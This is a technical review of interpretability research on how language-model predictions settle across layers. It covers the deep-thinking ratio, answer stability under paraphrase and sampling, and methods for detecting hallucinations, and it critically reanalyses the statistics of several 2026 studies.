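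In the average curves, the probability of the model's final answer letter rose abruptly at a certain depth and stayed above those of the other letters. The rise came at similar layers for right and wrong answers in all five models. The main difference was that the chosen letter ended with a lower probability when it was wrong. The distributions of prediction depth also peaked at similar layers for right and wrong answers. Kim and colleagues conclude that models commit to an answer at certain layers largely regardless of uncertainty.

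They treat every wrong answer as uncertain, so their evidence is more directly about correctness than uncertainty. For example, a model that names Istanbul as Turkey's capital would count as uncertain, even if it firmly associates Turkey with Istanbul.

A second analysis correlated prediction depth with incorrectness for each model and dataset. It found a small but consistent tendency for wrong answers to settle later, which appears as a positive correlation. Counting multiple versions of some datasets, the table has 17 rows for five models, or 85 correlations. According to the paper's text, 97% are positive and 80% are below 0.300, but in the table 81 of the 85 (95%) are positive and only 58 (68%) are below 0.300. The average is 0.23 and the highest value is 0.484. Three of the four negative values come from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions.

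A correlation of 0.23 means prediction depth accounts for about 5% of the variation in correctness. If half the answers were right and the depths were normally distributed, this correlation would correspond to an AUROC of about 0.63. The CoE scores achieved roughly the same AUROC on knowledge questions, although with other models and questions. Similar peaks don't rule out such a difference, because wrong answers can be more common at the later peaks.

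### Does the gap grow with competence?

The delay for wrong answers was larger on datasets where a model performed better. Kim and colleagues measured performance with Cohen's kappa, which adjusts accuracy for guessing (0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The trend was statistically significant for Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B-Instruct, narrowly missed significance for Llama-3-8B-Instruct (p = 0.06), and was not significant for the two larger models. The researchers suggest this is preliminary evidence that more competent models may adapt their use of layers to uncertainty.

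Lucky guesses could produce the same trend. Suppose that, on questions with four options, known answers settle two layers earlier than guesses. A model that knows 20% of the answers and guesses the rest gets 40% right, half of them by luck, so its right answers settle on average only one layer earlier than its wrong ones. If it knows 80%, it gets 85% right, few of them by luck, and the gap grows to 1.9 layers, even though the model treats guesses the same way in both cases.

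The larger models show no clear trend, which also counts against the competence explanation. A direct test would be to ask one model the same questions at different stages of its training.

### The deep-thinking ratio

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, start from a different expectation. They reason that a token takes more effort if its prediction is still changing in the late layers, and that more effort of this kind should go with better reasoning. Their deep-thinking ratio is the share of tokens in a response that settle in roughly the last 15% of the layers. For token $t$, let $d_{t,\ell}$ be the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the distribution at layer $\ell$ and the final one. The settling depth and the ratio are

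$$c_t=\min\Big\{\ell:\min_{j\le \ell} d_{t,j}\le 0.5\Big\},\qquad \text{ratio}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{1}\big[c_t\ge\lceil 0.85L\rceil\big]$$

$\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. In the 36-layer gpt-oss-120B, a token counts as deep if it settles at layer 31 or later.

The inner minimum is the lowest divergence up to the current layer, so it can never rise. This makes $c_t$ the first layer where the divergence crosses the threshold, although the paper presents the running minimum as a way to "enforce a strict notion of settling". In the earlier ten-layer example, the divergence first crossed the threshold at layer 3 but settled permanently at layer 9, where the deep region of a ten-layer model starts. That token is therefore not deep under the published formula, but it would be if the divergence had to stay below the threshold.

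The paper doesn't give the unit of the divergence, but it must be bits. Chen and colleagues also tried a threshold of 0.75 and still found a positive relationship with accuracy. In nats the divergence can't exceed 0.693, so at that threshold every token would have settled at layer 1 and every ratio would have been zero.

It is less clear whether the lens applies the final normalisation. The printed formula omits it and multiplies the intermediate hidden state directly by the output matrix. If the code does the same, the length of the hidden state affects the probabilities the lens gives. In the earlier three-token example, shrinking the state to a fifth of its length without changing its direction would lower the probability of "Warsaw" from 0.87 to 0.47. Hidden states usually get longer with depth, so some tokens could appear to settle late only because their hidden states were short in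 earlier layers.

### Correlations over five bins

Chen and colleagues tested eight model variants. They ran gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b at low, medium and high reasoning levels, which a user sets in the instructions, and also tested Qwen3-30B-Thinking and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on solutions by DeepSeek-R1. The benchmarks were GPQA-Diamond and three mathematics contests: AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025. AIME is an American school competition with 30 problems a year, and HMMT is a student tournament.

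For every question, each variant produced 25 responses. The researchers sorted the responses by their ratio into five bins, calculated the average accuracy in each bin, and correlated accuracy with the ratio. They did the same for other scores, including self-certainty, which is high when the output distributions are far from uniform. These are the correlations averaged over the eight variants:

| Benchmark | Deep-thinking ratio | Self-certainty | Fewer tokens |
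|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| AIME 2024 | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.74 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| HMMT 2025 | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| All four | 0.687 | 0.605 | 0.594 |

The ratio correlated positively with accuracy in 30 of the 32 combinations of model variant and benchmark. Both exceptions were on AIME 2024, where the correlation was −0.192 for gpt-oss-20b with medium reasoning and −0.657 for Qwen3-30B-Thinking. On AIME 2025, which has the same format, the correlation for Qwen3-30B-Thinking was 0.855, so choosing the direction of the score from one year's results would have given the wrong direction for the other year.

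The results in *Think Deep, Not Just Long* support a weaker claim than the researchers' lay summary for the ICML conference, which says that the ratio tracks correct answers far more reliably than length does. Reversed length had the higher correlation in 12 of the 32 combinations. One variant, gpt-oss-120b at the low reasoning level, lowers reversed length's average because its longer responses were more accurate on three of the four benchmarks. Without that variant, reversed length averages 0.75 and the ratio 0.68. *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) also found a negative relationship between length and accuracy for Qwen3 and gpt-oss models.

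Chen and colleagues object that reversing the sign of length is a correction made after seeing the results. The objection has some force, because length changed sign for one variant, whereas they had a reason in advance to expect a positive sign for the ratio. But the ratio also changed sign, in two combinations compared with three for length.

A correlation over five bins also gives little information about single answers, because averaging removes the variation within each bin. If the accuracies in five equally spaced bins were 58%, 59%, 60%, 61% and 62%, the correlation over the bins would be 1. Over individual answers, the bin number would have a correlation of only about 0.03 with correctness and an AUROC of about 0.52. The value of 0.687 over bins is therefore not stronger evidence than the 0.23 over individual answers in the multiple-choice study.

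For scale, *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) reports correlations of 0.20 to 0.37 between accuracy and a confidence-based score in five reasoning models, apparently over individual responses. An AUROC for the deep-thinking ratio would allow a proper comparison, but Chen and colleagues don't report one. With only five points, a single correlation needs to reach about 0.88 to be significant at the usual 5% level, and 12 of the 32 values do.

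### Comparing answers to the same question

The correlation could also reflect differences in question difficulty. Chen and colleagues don't specify whether they formed the bins separately for each question. If they pooled all responses, the high-ratio bins could contain mostly easy questions and the low-ratio bins mostly hard ones. The ratio would then help identify easy questions but not help choose between two answers to the same question.

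*Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) shows how large this effect can be for another score, the logit gap, which measures the model's preference for one token over the alternatives. When a correct response was paired with an incorrect one from a different question, the correct one had the higher score 80.1% of the time, compared with only 58.3% when both came from the same question. Pairs from different questions made up 99.05% of all pairs, so the pooled AUROC was 0.799 and did not reflect the weak result within questions.

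The selection method Think@n tests the deep-thinking ratio by comparing responses to the same question. It starts 48 responses to each question, calculates the ratio from the first 50 tokens of each response, and finishes only the 24 with the highest ratios. It then takes a majority vote on their answers. Chen and colleagues compared it with a vote over all 48 responses and with votes over half of them, chosen by length or by self-certainty. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over ten trials.

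| Model and benchmark | All 48 | Shortest half | Self-certainty half | Think@n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, AIME 2025 | 92.7 | 87.3 | 87.3 | 94.7 |
| gpt-oss-120b, AIME 2024 | 92.7 | 88.0 | 91.3 | 93.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b, HMMT 2025 | 80.0 | 77.3 | 78.0 | 80.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b, GPQA-Diamond | 73.8 | 73.3 | 76.0 | 74.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2025 | 86.7 | 90.0 | 86.7 | 90.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2024 | 93.3 | 90.0 | 90.0 | 93.3 |
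| Qwen3-4B, HMMT 2025 | 63.3 | 63.3 | 63.3 | 66.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, GPQA-Diamond | 67.8 | 68.2 | 68.2 | 69.7 |

Think@n scored at least as high as the full vote in all eight rows and averaged 1.5 percentage points higher. On a 30-problem contest, that is about half a problem.

It also cut the number of generated tokens by 48–50%. For gpt-oss-120b on AIME 2025, the number fell from 307,600 to 155,400 per problem. This reduction comes from finishing only half the responses, so choosing the half at random would save just as many tokens. The accuracy of a vote over a random half is missing. If it were close to that of the full vote, most of the benefit would come from drawing fewer samples and little from the ratio.

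On AIME 2025, gpt-oss-120b reached 94.7% when the ratio was computed from the first 50 tokens, between 92.0% and 92.7% with 100 to 2,000 tokens, and 94.0% with the complete responses. There is no obvious reason why 50 tokens should work better than 500. Chen and colleagues chose the 50-token setting on this benchmark and then used it for all of them, so the AIME 2025 result is not an independent test. The full vote also scores 92.7% in the main results but 90.0% in the comparison of openings, with identical compute, so the gain from Think@n is either 2.0 or 4.7 points.

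An average response from gpt-oss-120b on this benchmark is about 6,400 tokens long, so a 50-token opening is less than 1% of it. One token changes the ratio of such an opening by 2 percentage points. In the paper's sample responses to an AIME problem, the ratio is 19.0% for the correct response and 13.9% for the incorrect one, a difference that would amount to two or three tokens in a 50-token opening.

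Excluding the discarded openings, the 24 selected responses also averaged about 6,400 tokens, so Think@n was not simply picking the shorter ones. The result for complete responses is more convincing evidence that the ratio carries some information about which responses to the same question are correct, because it doesn't depend on a few opening tokens.

### How many tokens count as deep

Later work shows how much the ratio depends on the settling rule. In *Integrated and Cross-Architecture Interpretation of LLM Reasoning*, Yauw, Kou and Yang (2026) applied the ratio to three reasoning models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They kept the threshold of 0.5 and the depth fraction of 0.85, but normalised each hidden state before reading it and required the divergence to stay below the threshold. They conclude that the measure "fires on too many tokens" to be useful on its own.

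The stricter rule probably contributes to this. A token can't settle permanently before its first crossing, so requiring the divergence to stay low can only increase the number of deep tokens. Hu's results for gpt-oss-20B also suggest a high count under a permanent rule, since half the tokens reached their lasting top prediction at a relative depth of 0.87 or later. The two sample responses from Chen and colleagues, generated by the larger gpt-oss-120b, have ratios below 20%.

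Yauw and colleagues tried to narrow down the deep tokens by combining them with information peaks, which are tokens at which the final hidden state has an unusually strong statistical relationship with the correct answer. Between 63% and 94% of the peaks were also deep tokens, depending on the model and subject. In their main results, they don't compare this with the share of all tokens that are deep. If 80% of all tokens were deep, about 80% of a random selection would be deep too.

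They didn't test whether the ratio predicts accuracy, and no independent group seems to have published such a test as of October 2026. The evidence for the correlation with accuracy therefore comes from one study, in which six of the eight variants use one of two sets of model weights.

### Why late settling changes sign

The two studies measured different kinds of token. The multiple-choice study measured the answer token itself, so uncertainty between "B" and "C" is directly related to whether the answer is correct. The deep-thinking ratio covers thousands of tokens, most of them from the steps leading to an answer. A model could therefore settle late on answer letters it gets wrong and still have a higher ratio in its correct solutions.

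The final answer to a long solution may follow a different pattern. In a sample response from gpt-oss-120b, Chen and colleagues found that the answer "13" surfaced in earlier layers after it had first appeared in the text. The model can copy an answer that is already in the text, so the settling depth of a later copy may be a poor indicator of how hard the problem was.

Differences in vocabulary could produce the positive sign without any difference in effort. In the same sample response, function words such as "and" and "is" often settled early, while tokens after an operator or equals sign settled late, so a solution with many calculations will tend to have a higher ratio than one with long passages of doubt. The paper's incorrect AIME response ran to 27,724 tokens, contained repeated doubts about how to interpret the geometry, and ended with a guess. The correct one took 3,725 tokens.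 The incorrect response had about 3,850 deep tokens and the correct one about 710, so if each deep token is a unit of effort, the incorrect response took over five times as much effort.

In *LayerLens*, Rathi (2026) measured how word type affects the settling layer in Qwen3-0.6B, using 2,500 sentences from sources such as news articles and children's stories. Predictions of conjunctions settled at layer 21.9 of 28 on average, and those of proper nouns at layer 27.9. Word types that settled late were also harder to predict. For 81% of verbs, the top token didn't match the actual word at any layer, compared with 33% of determiners such as "the". Word type can therefore produce an association between late settling and prediction errors in ordinary text, whereas calculations produce one between late settling and correct solutions. Word type can't explain the multiple-choice result, because every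 prediction there was an answer letter.

Rathi also reports that tokens whose rank improved sharply only in the last quarter of the layers were wrong 86.1% of the time. This matches the direction of the correlation in the multiple-choice study. However, the method tracks the rank of the word that actually comes next in the text, so it can't be used to predict errors before the right answer is known.

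Question difficulty could explain both the positive and the negative correlation. In the multiple-choice study, hard questions may cause both late settling and wrong answers. If hard questions also delayed settling for every token in a long solution, the ratio would be highest on those questions and would correlate with wrong answers. But hard questions may also produce longer responses in which the extra tokens are mostly easy, which would lower the ratio.

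The reasoning levels of gpt-oss-120b show that such dilution is possible. On AIME 2025 and GPQA-Diamond, higher levels gave better accuracy but lower ratios, even though the model's weights were the same. Within most settings, by contrast, more late settling went with better answers. Chen and colleagues suggest that at higher levels the model spreads its computation over more tokens instead of revising each one as deeply, and they warn that the ratio might not be comparable between models or modes.

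The choice of lens and distance can also reverse the sign of the correlation. The multiple-choice study used a tuned lens and the top answer letter, while the deep-thinking ratio uses a logit lens and the whole distribution. For Pythia 12B on QQP, switching from a tuned lens to a logit lens turned a positive correlation negative. When Chen and colleagues replaced the Jensen–Shannon divergence with KL divergence for gpt-oss-120b at medium reasoning, the correlation on AIME 2025 changed from 0.869 to −0.698. With a version based on the cosine similarity between hidden states, the correlation was 0.633 on AIME 2025 and 0.172 on HMMT 2025.

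They suggest that KL divergence becomes artificially small when early predictions are spread over many tokens. But they measure it from the final distribution to the intermediate one, and in that direction a flat early prediction gives a large value. A more likely cause is that they kept the threshold at 0.5, which is usually much stricter for the unbounded KL divergence and moves many tokens into the deep group.

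The models' training also differs, since the ratio study used reasoning models and the multiple-choice study did not. Furuya and Tanimura found that the relationship between movement and correctness reversed between models with a similar difference in training.

The difference between an answer letter and a whole solution seems the most likely explanation, because both results could then hold in the same model. To test this, researchers could have a reasoning model answer the same multiple-choice questions twice, once immediately with a letter and once after writing out its working, and apply the same lens and settling rule to both. If wrong letters still settled late while correct solutions still had higher ratios within each question, neither the lens nor the model's training could have caused the reversal.

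## How to test whether a trajectory predicts a stable answer

The studies of movement and settling depth compared their scores with whether answers were correct. Testing for stability instead requires measuring how often the model's answer to each question changes when nothing relevant has changed. A useful trajectory measure would predict those changes from a single run more accurately than the final margin or entropy, which the model's output already provides.

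### Measuring how often an answer changes

The test starts with a reference answer, which the model gives to the original prompt with greedy decoding. The researcher then collects three sets of variants:

- answers to rewordings that leave the correct answer unchanged
- repeated samples from the original prompt at a fixed temperature, the setting that controls how random the sampling is
- answers to the original prompt after adding a small random vector to one hidden state

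For each set, the flip rate is the share of the $K$ variants whose answer $a_k$ differs from the reference answer $a_0$:

$$F=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbb{1}[a_k\ne a_0]$$

The three rates belong in separate columns because an answer can stay the same under every rewording and still change under sampling. *Stability-Aware Prompt Optimization for Clinical Data Abstraction* (2026) calculates the first kind of rate for each example and proposes correlating it with the model's uncertainty.

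An unusual reference answer can distort the flip rate. If the original prompt gives "Istanbul" and ten rewordings all give "Ankara", the flip rate is 100%, although ten of the eleven answers agree. The share of pairs that disagree, 10 out of 55 or 18%, describes this case better. Ten variants also give only a rough estimate of the flip rate. If the true rate is 20%, the standard error is about 13 percentage points.

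Some edits change the question rather than its wording. *Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA* (2026) adds a "none of the above" option to questions about clinical images and tests whether uncertainty on the original question predicts which correct answers will become wrong. The results vary with the model and the edit. A new option can be a legitimate reason for a different answer, so these changes measure something different from instability under rewording.

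The comparison also has to stay within one model. In *Who Flips?* (2026), counterarguments changed 17.5% of initially correct answers from Qwen3.5-35B and 97.3% of those from Llama-3.1-8B. If data from both models were pooled, a trajectory measure could appear to predict flips merely because its typical values differ between the models.

### What the margin and entropy already predict

A token flips only if the shift in the scores exceeds its margin, so the margin is an obvious baseline. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, examined this relationship in 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 models. Where margins were narrow, the alterations pushed them down about as often as up. For small shifts, this gives an approximate flip rate per token:

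$$F_{\text{token}}\approx\tfrac12\,\rho(0)\,\mathbb{E}|\Delta m|$$

Here $\rho(0)$ is the density of tokens with margins near zero, and $\mathbb{E}|\Delta m|$ is the average size of the shift. If the density near zero is 4% of tokens per unit of margin and the average shift size is 0.5, about 1% of tokens flip. The formula covers only swaps between the top two tokens, and Felicio found that a third token sometimes overtakes both.

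Rounding can also create flips. In Felicio's experiments with the 16-bit arithmetic common in language models, the top two tokens tied exactly in 0.15–6.21% of greedy steps. A tiny disturbance can break such a tie, so a stability test should compute the final scores at higher precision.

Entropy and the logit margin between the top two tokens are related but not interchangeable. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01, the entropy is only 1.07 bits, but the margin is just 0.02. If one token has a probability of 0.30 and seventy others have 0.01 each, the entropy is 5.2 bits and the margin is 3.4. For this reason, *Precision on Demand* (2026) plots flips caused by lower numerical precision against both quantities.

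*Beyond Confidence* (2026) proposes a related baseline, a safety margin based on how far the last hidden state can move before the output distribution changes too much.

### Same path length, different flip rates

Suppose hidden states have two entries, and the first entry is the margin of answer $a$ over answer $b$. For each of two questions, the state starts at (0,1) and moves to (0,3). The last layer then moves it to (3,7) for question 1 and to (1.4,7.8) for question 2. Each path has a step of length 2 and a step of length 5, so both have length 7.

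Ten rewordings shift the final margin by −3.5, −2.5, −2, −1.6, −1, 0, 1, 1.5, 2 and 2.5. Only the first shift flips the answer to question 1, while the first four flip the answer to question 2. Question 3 has the same original path as question 1, but its rewordings shift the margin twice as far.

| Question | Path length | Final margin | Flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 3 | 1 of 10 |
| 2 | 7 | 1.4 | 4 of 10 |
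| 3 | 7 | 3 | 4 of 10 |

Path length predicts none of these differences. The margin separates question 1 from question 2, but not from question 3, because it measures only how large a shift the answer can withstand. A trajectory measure would add information to the margin if it predicted how large the shifts will be. No measure of the path, including its length, can do that here, because questions 1 and 3 share the same path.

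A proper test would fit one predictor of flips on the margin and entropy, and a second on those two plus the trajectory measure. It would then compare their AUROCs on held-out questions, labeled by whether the answer flipped at least once. Repeatedly resampling these questions and scoring both predictors on each resample gives a confidence interval for the difference in AUROC.

A test needs to compare paraphrases that changed the answer with paraphrases that left it unchanged. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) applies a logit lens to cases in which a paraphrase turned a correct answer into a wrong one. In its examples, the model's preference moved towards the wrong token in late layers. But the runs on the original prompt and the paraphrase had to differ by the last layer because their outputs differed, so these cases alone are not enough to tell whether the trajectory predicts stability.

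### The closest published comparison

No published study seems to have run this full test on a measure of the layerwise path. Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026) come closest in *Confidence Without Cause*, but they probed the hidden state at only one layer. They wrote four versions of each of 155 physics problems, differing in one irrelevant detail, and used a computer algebra program to confirm that the detail could not affect the answer.

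One problem asks for the kinetic energy of a 2 kg object moving at 6 m/s and also mentions the floor area of the laboratory. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered 36 joules whether the floor measured 10, 20, 40 or 80 square metres, but the probability of that answer at 80 square metres was only about 36% of its value at 10. Mishra and colleagues label a problem as sensitive if the log-probability of the correct answer falls by at least 0.5 in any version, a fall in probability of about 40%. By this definition, 70 of 140 problems were sensitive for Qwen, 32 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and only 25 for both.

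The probe at layer 18 of Qwen's 28 layers predicted sensitivity with an AUROC of 0.760, compared with 0.727 for a predictor fitted to entropy. The 95% interval for the difference ran from −0.074 to 0.141, so it is unclear which is better. Adding hidden states to a predictor that used nine output and prompt measures, including entropy and prompt length, raised its AUROC from 0.705 to 0.772, but the interval for this increase also included zero, though only barely.

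The hidden state may therefore contain some extra information, but 135 problems were too few to show that it does. The researchers also picked the best of 28 layers without adjusting for having chosen among them. Their label measures falling confidence, so a problem can count as sensitive even if the answer never changes, as in the kinetic energy example.

### Bending the path and changing the entropy

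King and colleagues go beyond prediction by intervening on a token-wise trajectory in middle layers (layer 21 of 48 in GPT-2 XL and layer 11 of 32 in Pythia-2.8B). Their curvature score for a token averages the three most recent bends in the trajectory.

For each token, they added 300 small vectors to its hidden state and correlated the resulting changes in curvature with the changes in next-token entropy. They repeated this with five ways of choosing the vector's direction:

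- any direction in the full space
- directions within a random two-dimensional plane
- directions in which hidden states generally vary most
- the main directions of the text's own path from token to token
- the plane of the path's last two steps

King and colleagues found that changes in curvature were reliably related to entropy only in the last two of the five cases, where the vector lay along the model's own trajectory. The relationship was strongest for the plane of the last two steps.

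Random vectors hardly change the curvature, which makes them hard to compare with vectors in the plane of the last two steps. If successive steps are equally long, an in-plane vector can change the average bend by almost 4 degrees, while a random one in GPT-2 XL's 1,600 dimensions typically changes it by around 0.1 degrees. King and colleagues reweighted their samples to match the sizes of the curvature changes. This is the right correction, but few in-plane vectors change the curvature as little as random ones do, so the matched comparison relies on a small part of the data.

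Curvature may not be the cause of a change in entropy, even when the effect is reliable. The plane of the last two steps includes the direction back to the previous token's state, so moving the current state within that plane can also make it more or less similar to the previous one. Entropy could change because of that similarity rather than the curvature.

King and colleagues found separate evidence by training 12-layer GPT-2 models. Penalizing curvature in layers 7 and 8 lowered entropy on all three datasets, and rewarding curvature raised entropy on two. The effects were small, and the analysis included only sentences whose curvature had changed in the intended direction.

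Neither experiment measured whether the answer changed or was correct. A disturbance can raise the entropy by spreading probability among unlikely tokens without changing the answer. Researchers could adapt the intervention to layerwise trajectories by adding vectors in the plane of the last two layer updates and counting how many answers change, compared with random vectors that shift the final margin by the same amount.

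### Identical prompts that fork

A model sampled repeatedly on the same prompt can give both right and wrong answers. In *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, Akarlar (2026) drew 20 samples at a temperature of 0.7 for each of 61 prompts from Qwen2.5-1.5B, which has 28 layers. A prompt counted as forking if at least two samples were correct and at least two were wrong. Of the 27 prompts that forked, Akarlar analyzed the trajectories of 24. For example, when asked to complete a sentence about the capital of Myanmar, the model gave the correct answer, Naypyidaw, in 3 samples and a wrong answer, such as Yangon, in 17.

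Right and wrong runs of the same prompt had identical hidden states until the model produced its first token, because the computation before sampling is deterministic. The hidden states usually diverged at the next step, once the runs had different input tokens. A trajectory taken only from the prompt could therefore predict at most how often runs of that prompt diverge.

Akarlar then used activation patching, which replaces a hidden state in one run with the corresponding state from another. Copying a wrong run's state into a right run at layer 20 made the answer wrong in 87.5% of trials. Copying a right run's state into a wrong run worked best at layer 24, where it corrected 33.3% of wrong runs. Averaged over all 28 layers, the rates were 68.5% and 16.0%. Akarlar interprets this asymmetry as evidence that wrong answers act like attractors, regions that are easy to enter and hard to leave.

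The controls support only part of this interpretation. Resampling the prompts gave a correct answer 10.4% of the time, and copying a state from a correct run on a different prompt repaired 12.5% of wrong runs. Akarlar reports these baselines for repair but none for the opposite direction, such as how often a correct run turns wrong after receiving an unrelated state. If the model rarely answers these prompts correctly, almost any disturbance might make a correct run wrong.

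The peak values are also uncertain. Patching used eight prompts with three trials each, so one trial changes a rate by about 4 percentage points. Patching layer 20 produced wrong answers in 87.5% of trials in the sweep over layers, but in 58.3% when a later experiment repeated the patch at a single step. Choosing the best of 28 layers probably exaggerated the first figure. Akarlar calls the best-layer results exploratory and recommends at least 100 trials per condition. All results come from one small model, and a program classified the answers by searching for expected phrases.

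A probe on the prompt's hidden state predicted the share of wrong samples with a correlation of 0.776. But within the three largest categories of prompt, the correlations were −0.05, −0.20 and 0.45, none statistically significant, so the probe may mostly have recognised the type of prompt. The share of wrong samples also differs from the flip rate, because a prompt that always leads to a wrong answer can still be stable.

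### Wrong answers that stay the same

The model answered nine of Akarlar's 61 prompts wrongly in all 20 samples. Eight of those prompts were about invented things, such as the "Treaty of Borgovia", and the model may have made up different details each time. A stubborn hallucination is a stricter case, in which the model gives the same wrong answer with high confidence.

Liew, Tan and Abdul Majeed (2026), in *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations*, define it as a wrong answer whose output distribution hardly changes when noise is added to the input embeddings $x$:

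$$\mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}\big[D_{\text{KL}}(p(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid x+\epsilon))\big]\le\delta$$

Both well-established facts and errors can produce stable answers, so stability can't be equated with truth. Suppose 100 answers never flip, and 80 are right and 20 are wrong. All have a flip rate of 0, so the flip rate has an AUROC of 0.5 for correctness. A trajectory measure that perfectly predicted flip rates would do no better on these answers. Detecting the 20 errors would require information about something other than stability.

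Liew and colleagues look for that information in gradients, which indicate how the model's weights would have to change to make its answer more probable. They compare the gradient in the last layer before and after adding noise to the embeddings:

$$S=\lVert g\rVert\,\big(1-\cos(g,g')\big)$$

A high score means a large gradient whose direction changes easily, which the researchers expect when the model has memorised an error. To test the score on confident answers, they drew five samples per question and kept only the questions whose samples largely agreed in meaning. The table gives the AUROC for separating right from wrong answers. Semantic entropy measures disagreement in meaning between samples.

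| Model and dataset | Semantic entropy | EigenScore | Gradient score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, TriviaQA | 0.687 | 0.671 | 0.698 |
| Llama-2-7B, SQuAD | 0.584 | 0.600 | 0.737 |
| Llama-2-7B, Natural Questions | 0.612 | 0.578 | 0.702 |
| Llama-3-8B, TriviaQA | 0.663 | 0.669 | 0.719 |
| Llama-3-8B, SQuAD | 0.592 | 0.586 | 0.782 |
| Llama-3-8B, Natural Questions | 0.715 | 0.757 | 0.766 |

The gradient score beat the best of six baselines in every row, by as little as 0.005 and as much as 0.118. The selected answers may not all have been stable. A version of semantic entropy based only on how samples divide between meanings should score 0.5 if all samples agree, but it scored 0.58 to 0.76, so either some disagreement remained or the scores used different samples.

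The score may also partly measure confidence, because the gradient shrinks towards zero as the answer's probability approaches 1. Liew and colleagues warn that the score could flag rare but true facts, which a model may also have memorised from few examples. Their experiments cover only older models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

### Repeating the same claim

Hidden states can also become stable while the answer changes. Hu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Answers Are Contextually Persuadable*, studied prompts that ask a question and then assert the same answer up to 1,000 times. They prove that, as the number of repetitions grows, the hidden state at a fixed position after the repetitions approaches a limit at every layer. This convergence happens across repetitions, not layers, so it doesn't imply that a prediction settles early in the network.

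The proof relies on attention being a weighted average. Each extra copy contributes nearly the same information, and the effects of its position average out over many copies, so the average approaches a fixed value. The proof then extends this result layer by layer. It assumes an unlimited context window, bounded hidden states and rotary position encoding, a common method that makes attention depend on the distance between tokens.

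As the number of copies grows, the gap between the repeated answer and the original approaches a limit that may favour either answer. Suppose the repeated answer trails the original by 2 before any repetition, and $N$ copies change the gap to $-2+3N/(N+10)$. The gap approaches 1, and the answer flips once there are more than 20 copies. If the 3 were 1.5, the gap would approach −0.5 and the answer would never flip.

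Hu and colleagues tested six models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. After 1,000 repetitions, 87% to 100% of layers had converged by their loosest criterion, but only 34% to 95% by their strictest. The sign of the estimated limiting gap predicted whether the answer changed, with average accuracy of 80% to 86% depending on the type of change and number of repetitions.

The accuracy figures need to be compared with a simple baseline, such as always predicting the positive outcome. For Falcon3-7B, one setting has an accuracy of 96.1% and an F1 score of 98.0%. F1 ignores correct predictions of the negative outcome, and the two values together imply that there were almost none. The baseline would therefore have been about as accurate or better. For five of the six models, roughly 90% or more of the correct predictions were of the positive outcome.

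The estimate also uses hidden states from a run that contains hundreds of repetitions, and that run's output already shows which answer the model prefers. To give advance warning, a trajectory measure would have to predict the change from the original question alone.

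## How to rule out length, dataset and baseline effects

A trajectory score can predict errors even if the path through the layers adds no information. Answer length, a quirk of the dataset or the hidden state at a single layer may predict the same errors with less computation. In a recent comparison of hallucination detectors, a classifier trained on differences between layers did no better than one trained on the hidden states themselves.

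### Five checks

Each of these checks catches a different error:

1. Compare the trajectory score with token count, final entropy and a classifier trained on one layer's hidden state. This catches a score that only repeats what a simpler measure already provides.
2. Compare answers of similar length. This catches a score that works because wrong answers tend to be longer. The length groups need to be narrow, since a wide group still mixes short and long answers.
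3. Fix the sign, layers and thresholds before seeing the test labels. This catches a score that looks good only because someone picked the best of many versions. Suppose 32 layers each give a useless score, and the test set has 50 correct and 50 wrong answers. If the scores are independent, the best layer typically reaches an AUROC of about 0.63 once the researcher also chooses the sign. Scores from neighbouring layers are similar in practice, so the inflation is smaller.
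4. Hold out whole datasets and whole models. This catches a classifier that has learned to recognise a topic, a format or a particular model's habits.
5. Calculate uncertainty by resampling questions, not single answers. This catches false precision. If 100 questions have 25 answers each, and correctness correlates at 0.5 between answers to the same question, the 2,500 answers estimate average accuracy only as precisely as about 192 independent ones.

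The length check, which compares answers of equal length, can remove a real effect. If a model writes more when it is unsure, the check discards part of the difference between sure and unsure answers. It tests whether the path helps predict errors beyond what token count predicts, so a path can fail the check and still be related to errors. StALT passed a version of this check, but only for one model and one dataset.

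### Datasets that give away the answer

In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) tested 22 methods for detecting hallucinations (responses with false or unsupported statements) on Llama-3.3-70B. They also tested four of these methods on eleven other models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters. In these results, a higher score should indicate a hallucination.

The study used six datasets. For HaluEval, MedHallu, TruthfulQA and a set of legal questions, the model reads prewritten answers, and Hussain and Kantarcioglu say the prompt contains both the right answer and the wrong one. They describe the responses in RAGTruth and HaluBench as freely generated and labeled afterwards.

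TXTEMB is a similarity score built to test how well hallucinations can be detected from the text alone. It represents each answer by its words, with more weight on rare ones, and calculates the cosine similarity between the hallucinated answer and the reference answer. It reached an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval without using the language model.

The table shows some of the results for Llama-3.3-70B. DRIFT, DRIFT-concat and SAPLMA are classifiers trained on labelled hidden states. HalluShift measures the cosine distance between two layers, MIND trains on entropy-derived labels, and SelfCheckGPT checks ten sampled answers for contradictions.

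| Method | HaluEval | TruthfulQA | HaluBench | RAGTruth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TXTEMB (text only) | 0.98 | 0.69 | 0.77 | – |
| DRIFT | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.47 |
| DRIFT-concat | 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.47 |
| SAPLMA | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.46 |
| HalluShift | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.52 |
| MIND | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
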